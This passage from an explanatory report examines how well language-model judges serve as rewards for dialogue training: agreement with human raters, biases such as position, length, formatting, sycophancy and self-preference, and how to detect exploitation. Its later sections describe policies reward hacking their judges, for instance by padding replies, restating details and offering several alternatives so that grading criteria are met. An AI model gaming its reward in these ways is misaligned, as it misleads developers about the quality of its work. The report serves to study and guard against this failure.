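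MT-Bench is easier for judges, partly because answers to its mathematics, coding and fact-extraction questions often contain an error that a judge can point to. The chatbots also ranged from the small LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, so in many comparisons one was much stronger than the other.

Results also vary among collections of longer conversations. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between two final replies in conversations with at least four user turns. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a success only if GPT-4o picked the preferred reply both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 55.7% on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 75% to 76% on two other collections. A judge validated on one set of conversations may therefore not do as well on another.

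### Qualities that judges track well and poorly

Kumar and colleagues' study gives the most detail on empathy. It used 200 conversations from four collections, each with its own rating questions, for 21 questions in all. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions, with a median of 0.58. The experts agreed most on behaviour that a reader can point to in the text.

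| What the experts rated | Median weighted kappa between experts |
|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 |
| Exploring the other person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Asking questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 |

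Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and it tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For Emily's message, this suggests that a judge can reliably check whether a reply asks her a question or offers advice she didn't want. It is much harder to validate a judgment about whether the reply shows an understanding of her tiredness, because experts disagree about that too.

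There are two reasons for caution. First, people wrote the supportive replies in all four collections, and Lu and colleagues found that a judge can do well on human-written replies but fail on a model's. Second, some of the questions overlapped heavily. One set of nine included how far a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed and accepted, and the experts' answers to eight of the nine were largely predictable from their other answers. A rubric that lists such qualities separately may count one overall impression several times.

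Other dialogue studies mostly fit the pattern. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where assistants use software tools over several turns, the judge and human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.68 on whether the assistant completed the task and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on dialogue quality. In *Ask or Answer*, the weakest criterion for both the students and the judge was how well a reply drew on the particular user's situation.

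Judges agree with human raters less consistently on naturalness. The judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 on it and correctly ordered every clearly different pair of coding assistants. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which simulates patients for medical students, the judge's naturalness scores correlated at only 0.08 with the human average. That test used just 12 dialogues, and the two raters for each dialogue barely agreed with each other. The judge did better on a checklist of what the student should do in the consultation, especially at stations that involved only talking to the patient.

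Researchers can test a judge without asking people to rate conversations, by planting a known flaw and checking whether the judge finds it. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about research papers, medical abstracts and company reports. One conversation in each pair contained a single flaw, in one turn. In the other, which covered the same source, the assistant faced a similar situation but handled it properly. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

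The researchers tested 21 judges on 652 pairs. Needless refusals and invented answers were the easiest flaws to catch, because a refusal stands out in a conversation and a judge can check an invented fact against the source. The hardest flaws to catch were failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant and burying the answer in a muddled reply. In one muddled reply, every fact was correct, but the answer came halfway through the paragraph, after a technical aside. Both flaws matter in ordinary conversation, and a judge that misses them would reward a policy for guessing confidently at what the user meant.

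The task is difficult partly because the judge must name the flaw, and the weakest judges labeled far too many flaws as evasion. A reward only requires the judge to prefer the better conversation, but the judges also differed greatly when they simply rated conversations from 1 to 10. On a sample of 100 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

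Planted flaws give clearer labels than human ratings do, but not perfect ones. When the researchers checked 120 pairs by hand, they found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the hardest pairs. The method also suits some qualities better than others, since contradictions are easy to plant but there is no agreed way to make a reply slightly too cold for a grieving user. Because the conversations were about documents, a judge's success on them doesn't show that it can assess empathy.

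### When people disagree with each other

Disagreement among human raters limits how well any comparison with them can validate a judge. Subasic and colleagues had professional scriptwriters write conversations, such as one in which a customer tries to cancel a subscription, then asked language models to write alternative next turns. Five people compared each alternative with the original line for content and style, and judged whether the alternative was reasonable. The average kappa between raters was only 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

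The judge did much better when the raters agreed with each other. Its yes-or-no verdicts matched the most common human answer 93% of the time when all five raters agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. A single validation figure therefore depends partly on how many contested replies the sample contains. Leaving contested replies out makes the judge look better, but it will still have to score the ones the policy produces.

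Collecting more ratings helps if the disagreement is mostly noise. If the scores of two individual raters have a correlation of $r$, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ raters is

$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.33$, the average ratings of two panels of three would correlate at about 0.60, two panels of five at 0.71 and two panels of ten at 0.83. Group averages can be very consistent even when individuals often disagree, which also helps explain how Liu, Lowe and colleagues could find a correlation of 0.95 between two groups of raters.

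Combining raters' verdicts can also make a judge look better than the raters themselves. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, the average kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.51 on one set of 100 dialogues and 0.55 on another. Four judges reached 0.74 to 0.91 against the majority verdict of three raters. These figures don't show that the judges were more reliable than a person, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one rater's opinion.

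A judge can agree with the majority of human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than any of them. Suppose each yes-or-no question has a right answer, and three people and a judge each get it right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two of the people will agree with each other 68% of the time. The majority of the three will be right 89.6% of the time, so the judge will agree with the majority about 74% of the time. A fairer test compares the judge with the majority, and also compares a person whose vote wasn't counted in that majority with it.

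If human raters don't agree with each other at all, a high correlation between the judge's scores and their average means little. In the French study, the two raters' agreement on coherence was slightly below zero, yet the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human average. With 12 dialogues and two raters who didn't share a standard, that correlation could easily be luck.

More ratings don't help when people want different things. Suppose half the raters think Emily needs practical suggestions and half think she needs someone to listen. On a five-point scale, the first half might give a reply full of suggestions a 5 and the second half a 1, while a sympathetic reply gets the opposite scores. Both replies average 3, though no rater gave either one a 3. A larger panel would only estimate that average more precisely. A judge that reproduced the average perfectly would reward both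 replies equally, and one that scored suggestions slightly higher would train the policy to offer them to everyone.

When raters disagree about a broad quality, one option is to ask narrower questions that they agree on, such as whether a reply gives unsolicited advice. But a policy can do well on all of these and still sound cold. Another option is to tell the judge what the particular user wants and validate it against raters who have the same information. RLVER does something similar by giving each simulated user its own intention.

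## Testing the judge for bias

A judge can agree with human raters most of the time and still make the same kind of mistake whenever it disagrees with them. Random errors partly cancel out over a training run, but a judge that overrates long replies keeps pushing the policy toward longer ones. Agreement rates don't distinguish random errors from consistent ones, so developers test for bias directly by changing one feature that shouldn't affect the verdict, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes.

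The test needs a baseline, because a judge sometimes changes its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance reversals:

$$E=c-c_0$$

Here $c$ is the share of verdicts that change when the feature changes, and $c_0$ is the share that change when the researchers resend the original prompt. If the shares are 14% and 4%, the excess $E$ is 10 percentage points. The study covered two language-model judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The questions were mathematics, science, coding and general requests, with some roleplay, so the results apply only loosely to longer conversations.

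The result of a bias test also depends on which reply is changed. When the researchers added a fake citation to the worse of two replies, the median typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, because these models penalized replies with citations. When they added it to the better reply, accuracy fell to 41%. If they had added citations only to worse replies, this bias would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

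### Position

Position bias is a preference for a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by swapping the two replies and asking the judge again. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, the 2026 judges favored one position by at most 6 points, while the two judges from 2024 did so by 37 and 21 points. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges two identical replies and found almost no preference for either position.

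Both studies tested GPT-4o, which showed an excess of 21 points in one and almost no bias in the other. Soumik gave the judges identical replies and let them declare a tie, the obvious verdict in that case. Lukassen and colleagues used replies that differed and counted only verdicts that favored one of them.

Neither result shows much about how judges handle replies that differ but are close in quality, which are what a judge compares in a rollout group. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 7.2% of pairs when six models of varying ability wrote the answers, and on 25.0% when one model wrote all six. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14.3% and 43.6%. Some of these conflicts are random rather than due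 to position. Close pairs are hard for people too, and when different people judged the two orders, their verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of the harder pairs.

Older open models do worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and they picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the order must have influenced some verdicts. This matters for training because developers often choose small open models as cheap judges.

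When swapping the order of two replies reverses a judge's verdict, the judge often can't tell which reply is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' original verdicts matched the reference answer on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping changed the winner, compared with 60% to 69% of the other pairs. But order can also sway a judge that is able to notice the difference. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. When a capable model chose correctly in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw more than 86% of the time.

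The way researchers read the verdict can exaggerate position bias. To save computation, some take it from the probabilities of the judge's first token (a word or part of a word), but the judge may not begin with a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs where the judge did not begin with one. Verdicts read from the first token reversed on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer.

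### Length and formatting

Longer replies often contain more useful information, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. Soumik separated length from content by pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding new facts. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. In the table, +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it always chose the other.

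| Judge | Preference for the padded reply | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges favoured the longer reply when its extra length was useful. When the shorter reply was a full answer cut to about 40% of its original length, they chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

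Newer judges may be biased against long replies. All five judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study penalised padding when it was added to the better reply, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but it used a different measure and warns against generalising from it. A developer therefore has to test the particular model rather than assume that it favours long replies.

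Padding is harder to define in dialogue than in mathematics answers, where repeating the question adds nothing. A reply that rephrases what Emily said might be filler, or it might show her that someone was listening.

Judges could prefer markdown partly because it makes responses easier to read. Soumik checked this with two people and 30 pairs. On average, the people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap is large, even though the human sample is tiny.

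### Tone and assistant-like phrasing

Lukassen and colleagues also used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had one of these tones, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were at least as biased by tone as those from 2024. However, the rewriting may have made the answers less clear. The answers were also about mathematics and science, whereas in a supportive conversation tone is part of what the judge should assess.

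A better test for dialogue would keep a reply's warmth and content fixed and change only its assistant-like habits, such as a bulleted list or a closing offer of further help. Judges in Samanta and colleagues' study favoured group-chat lines that sounded like an AI assistant, so this bias seems worth testing for before training any conversational policy.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them when a good reply would not. To isolate it, researchers add a user's opinion to a question and compare two replies that differ only in whether they agree with that opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) ran this test on five reward models. On questions that a model had originally judged correctly, it favored the reply that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion 11.7% to 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. These were reward models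 judging factual answers, so the rates may not apply to prompted judges.

A judge's bias toward agreement is harder to isolate in emotional conversations because some agreement is appropriate. If a user writes that wanting a quiet house makes her a bad mother, a good reply would accept the feeling and dispute the conclusion. A useful test would give the judge two equally sympathetic replies that differ only in whether they endorse her claim.

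Rubric criteria can also encourage sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which a language model is given pairs of replies, one more sycophantic than the other, and asked which a judge would choose if it strongly prioritised a named value. A developer could run this test with "validates the user's feelings" as the value to find out before training whether that criterion is likely to reward sycophancy.

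### Preference for its own or related models' replies

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. A judge's own replies may win often because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for them with reference judgments of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally wrong answers from a similarly capable model. Without that comparison, ordinary mistakes on hard questions can look like self-preference.

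Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor replies from their own model family, with no judge scoring its own text. They kept the candidate family fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's replies won 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore scored about 7.6 percentage points higher with their own judge. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three would have shown a bias of 16 percentage points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, because Qwen's replies were better. Across all four families, the average preference was 6.7 percentage points.

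Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judge assigned tokens in same-family replies about twice the probability it assigned tokens in replies from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers when the models have distinctive writing styles. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections rather than generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the source of each selection was hidden, but labelling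 a selection as the judge's own raised its score. The two results are consistent if judges respond to both labels and familiar writing.

### What happened when ProactBench changed its judge

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such preferences can matter when a judge ranks dialogue models. The benchmark tests whether an assistant notices needs the user hasn't stated. In one conversation, the user has finished planning an event installation and mentions loading the car after work. The assistant gets credit for suggesting an order for packing the equipment, but none for wishing the user luck.

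GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring rubrics and served as the original judge. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 use the same rubrics to score the same replies from seven models on 50 of the 198 dialogues. The table gives overall scores out of 100.

| Model scored | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **69.2** | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | **64.6** | **64.6** |
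| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first under the other two judges. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each got their highest score from the judge in their own family, about 5 to 7.5 points above the average of their scores from the other two. General leniency can't explain this, because the three judges' average scores across all seven models were within a point of each other. The 95% intervals extend about 6 or 7 points either side of each score, so the top three models are practically tied under the Claude judge.

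All three judges ranked GPT-5.5 best at offering something useful after the user had said the task was finished. Its lead over the next model varied, from 25.5 points under GPT-5.4 to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. All three judges used GPT-5.4's rubrics, so changing the judge would not have removed any preference built into them. Some human evidence supports the rubrics. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see them while writing, people preferred its replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties.

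### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores that result when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. The judge and that model may be the same or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other.

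They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The original three models judged the trained copies, or students, against each other. For each student, the researchers calculated

$$\frac{w_{\text{related}}-\bar w}{\bar w}$$

where $w_{\text{related}}$ is its win rate under the judge that wrote its training data and $\bar w$ is the average of its win rates under that judge and the opponent's. The leakage score averages this over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

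With Mistral-7B as the student, leakage was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related models from the same families, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. Leakage was generally greater on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is a concern for dialogue.

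The 23.6% leakage came from training students to imitate whole answers. In another experiment, the students learned from GPT-4o's or Gemini's preferences between pairs of replies, and leakage was only 5.2%. Learning from preferences is closer to reinforcement learning from a judge, though without repeated rounds of sampling and scoring. A dialogue policy that first imitates GPT-4o's conversations and then trains on GPT-4o's scores would be exposed to leakage at both stages.

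The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier distinguished the three students 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing did differ in recognisable ways. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so about half of it remained.

### Which biases training can exploit

GRPO cancels any error that all the replies in a group share. Training can therefore exploit a judge's bias only if the bias affects some replies in the group more than others and the policy can control the feature that the judge favours.

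Suppose four replies deserve scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the judge adds 4 points to the first because it is long.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Judge's score | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The worst reply now ties for the highest score, and training makes it more likely. Training also makes the two middle replies less likely, although the judge scored them correctly.

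The same reasoning applies to the other biases.

| Bias | Varies within a group? | Under the policy's control? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Only when the judge compares replies | No | Noise |
| Length | Yes | Yes | Longer or shorter replies |
| Formatting and tone | Yes | Yes | More of the favoured style |
| Agreement with the user | When some replies agree more than others | Yes | More or less flattery |
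| Fixed bonus for a related model | No | No | None |
| Preference for familiar phrasing | Yes | Yes | Wording closer to the judge's own |

A judge's preference for related models affects evaluation and training differently. In ProactBench, a fixed bonus for related models can change which model ranks first. In a rollout group, every reply comes from the same policy, so the bonus cancels out. But if the preference comes from familiar wording, some replies will benefit more than others, and the policy can learn to write like the judge.

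Tests that count only reversed verdicts can miss biases that matter in training. For four of the features that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including tone and position, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If that probability were the reward, the shift would change the advantages even though the verdict stayed the same. Developers who train on scores should therefore measure changes in the scores.

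### Contradictory verdicts

Besides favoring particular features of a reply, a judge can contradict itself. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the judge scores one reply higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. In the second, its comparisons fit no ranking. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or call A and B equal and B and C equal but still prefer A to C. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the first kind occurred in 23.32% of pairs and the second in 15.22% of small sets of replies.

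These contradictions make the rewards in a rollout group depend on how the developer collects the verdicts. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner of a knockout tournament depends on which two replies are compared first. The problem is worse when the replies are similar. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs when different models wrote the answers, but on only 41.5% when one model wrote them all.

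The *TrustJudge* method replaces a single rating on a five-point scale with a probability-weighted average on a finer scale, much like the scores that Lee and colleagues used as rewards. For comparisons, it adds each outcome's probabilities across both orders of the replies and picks the most probable outcome. The method reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons to 14.89% and sets of comparisons that fit no ranking to 4.40%. Greater consistency doesn't remove a stable bias, since a judge that always chose the longer reply would be perfectly consistent.

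### What the usual remedies leave in place

The usual way to correct for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This cancels a preference for one position but also discards any real preference on those pairs. In Awuni and colleagues' study, this would affect more than half of the pairs. In Soumik's tests on LLMBar, a set of questions where the clearly better answer is superficially less appealing, swapping the order lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders keeps more information. Swapping does little about formatting bias, since it changed the judges' markdown preferences by at most 0.06 in Soumik's tests.

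**Controlling for length.** *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two ways to control for length, both designed for evaluation. One estimates how much length contributes to the judge's preferences and removes that part from the win rate. The other compares replies of similar length. In training, developers can deduct points for length, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did in the Emily example, but this could make replies too short if the judge already dislikes padding. Controlling for length does not remove the judge's other preferences. For example, the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found did not shrink when they accounted for length, measured quality and similarity of style.

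**Adding a rubric or asking for reasoning.** Soumik's five-criterion rubric did not significantly improve agreement with people on MT-Bench for any of the five judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison, contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16.1%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found self-preference in judges that used a rubric, and it was no weaker without one, so the rubric wasn't the cause.

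## Watching for exploitation of the judge during training

A judge can agree well with people and pass bias tests, yet fail once its scores become the reward. Validation measures its errors on a fixed sample of conversations, but training changes which conversations it scores. The policy produces more of the replies that the judge overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the validation sample.

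### Why a good test result doesn't protect the judge

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, ran into this problem while training a companion chatbot. They built two reward models to tell whether a person or a language model had written a line of chat. One was given only the line, while the other was also given the conversation before it. The line-only model was more accurate in testing, scoring 90.8% on ordinary cases and 90.6% on hand-picked difficult ones, compared with 89.5% and 31.3% for the other. But when the line-only model supplied the reward, the policy learned to write lines that sounded natural and ignored the logic of the conversation. Only the model given the conversation was usable for training.

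Test results were misleading for empathy too. The reward model WorldPM-72B scored 98.0% on the test set. The researchers' own judge scored 93.3%, but its answers counted as correct only if it was right whichever reply came first. In training, WorldPM-72B favoured longer replies whatever they contained, and reply length climbed to the maximum within a few steps. The researchers' judge produced no such jump. It compared each reply with a reference reply, which may explain part of the difference. When WorldPM-72B also used a reference, exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000.

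*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways in which optimising a score can go wrong, two of which matter most here. The first is that training selects for errors in the score as well as for quality. Suppose a score is the reply's true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Replies that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in quality, and error accounts for the other point. Quality still rises with the score, but only half as much.

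The second can make quality fall, because a rule that worked on the replies the reward model was trained on may stop working once the policy writes differently. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The same can happen with a prompted judge that was validated on other kinds of replies.

### Plotting the judge's score against an independent measure

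The basic way to spot exploitation is to plot the score that the policy is learning to raise alongside an independent measure of quality throughout training. This plot comes from a study by Gao and colleagues. They needed many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of replies. They used those labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

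The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$ and returns to its starting value where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta$, at a $d$ about 2.7 times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak was higher and came at a larger $d$.

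Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. In this study, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting point, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their plot uses the large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, so it can't show where that model misjudges what people want.

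For dialogue, the second line could come from human ratings, another judge or the probability that the policy assigns to replies people wrote. Developers should measure it on the same held-out conversations at regular intervals, starting before training. The two lines usually have different scales, so their directions are more informative than the distance between them. If both rise, the policy is probably improving, even if the judge's scores overstate the gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stage where a higher training score goes with strictly lower true reward.

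Developers can then go back to the version of the policy from before the score fell. That version's score on the measure used to choose it will be slightly too high, because they picked the highest of several noisy scores. A fresh set of human ratings gives a fairer final result.

### A dialogue policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports the clearest failure in conversation. The researchers trained a model to predict what a person would say next. They used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday two-person conversations written by people, and split its 11,118 training dialogues into 76,052 examples. For each example, the policy saw the conversation so far and wrote the next turn. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was both the policy and the training judge.

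The judge compared each reply with the one in the original dialogue. It scored, from 0 to 1, how similar the two were in meaning and, on the same scale, how much of the original reply's information the new one contained. The reward was the sum of the two scores. The researchers trained two versions of the policy with GRPO, using 16 replies per conversation. Only one version could reason before replying.

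They had checked candidate judges against human ratings of 50 examples. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, reached correlations of only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, so they dropped those criteria. Its correlations exceeded 0.5 on the two they kept. They used the small Qwen model as a cheaper substitute because its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on another 100 examples.

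That is weak support for the small judge. If people's ratings correlate at 0.5 with Claude's, and Claude's correlate at 0.5 with Qwen's, the correlation between people's ratings and Qwen's could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The paper does not report that correlation.

The judge's score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but two independent measures got worse. The first was the log-probability each model gave the real human replies, where closer to zero is better. The second was a blind comparison in which two people saw 100 replies from each model next to the real ones and chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie.

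| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| Imitation of real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real replies | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per token, as is usual, the original model gave a typical token of the real reply a probability of about 2.8%, and the policy that reasoned and was trained on the judge's score gave it about 0.004%. The human comparison shows that the replies also got worse, because the original model won more than a third of the time and the judge-trained policies never won. The fall in log-probability alone wouldn't prove this, since a policy can learn to answer well in words that the original speaker was unlikely to use.

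The judge-trained policies wrote long, overly accommodating replies. They restated details from the conversation, asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word and offered several alternative replies at once. Most of these habits suited the reward, because the judge checked whether a reply contained the original's information, and a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to contain it. Filters stopped some of the simpler exploits, and the researchers also tried a length-based reward, but the policies learned others.

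The two methods that did better used no judge. The simpler one fine-tuned the model to imitate the real replies. In the other, the model wrote a line of reasoning $z$ about the conversation $x$, and the researchers measured how probable that reasoning made the real reply $y$. They maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

which is the average log-probability of the real reply over the model's own attempts at reasoning. For each conversation, the model tried 16 lines of reasoning, and training made the more useful ones more likely. It also taught the model to predict the real reply from its reasoning. A long-winded reply earned nothing, because the reward depended only on the words that the person had used.

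The human comparison covered 100 conversations, too few for this method's 2.5-point lead over imitation to mean much. Both methods need a real reply for every training example, and both teach a policy to answer as people typically do. That suits a user simulator but may not suit a supportive chatbot, which should often do better than the typical reply.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a judge sees a person's real reply and the policy's reply, and rates from 1 to 7 which one the person wrote. Higher ratings favor the policy's reply, but the reward stops increasing at 5 because a reply that looks much more human than the real one may be exploiting the judge.

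### How far the small judge limits the lesson

A judge with 3 billion parameters is weak by current standards, so a better one might have prevented the failure. The same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which is some evidence for this. But the study didn't train any policy against Claude, and such a policy would be rewarded for exploiting Claude's errors rather than Qwen's. The criteria were also part of the problem because they gave the judge no basis for marking down irrelevant additions.

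An older experiment used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, as the judge and found a milder version of the problem. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 rated how fully each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on highly rated conversations between copies of GPT-4, on its own highly rated conversations, or on both in that order. People and GPT-4 then rated 28 conversations from each resulting model.

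| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The gap between GPT-4's scores and people's ratings widened with training, but people's ratings rose too, so the policy seems to have improved, though by less than GPT-4's scores suggested. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that a 7-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with GPT-4, but people still rated it almost a point lower.

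Only the goal ratings determined which conversations went into the training data, but the gap between GPT-4's and people's ratings also widened on knowledge, where GPT-4's rose by 0.68 points and people's fell by 0.14. It narrowed on believability, where people's ratings rose by 2.05 points and GPT-4's by 0.96. Selecting conversations by GPT-4's goal ratings may explain part of the widening on goals, but the largest jump in that gap came from imitating GPT-4's conversations, and GPT-4 may have overrated writing that resembled its own. The method also filtered finished conversations instead of updating the policy continuously, so it optimized less strongly against the judge's scores than GRPO would.

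More recently, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for counselling with a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising over 200 steps, but the policy's score on MindEval, a test of mental-health support conversations scored by a language model, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Scores from another judge, Kimi-K3, also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54.

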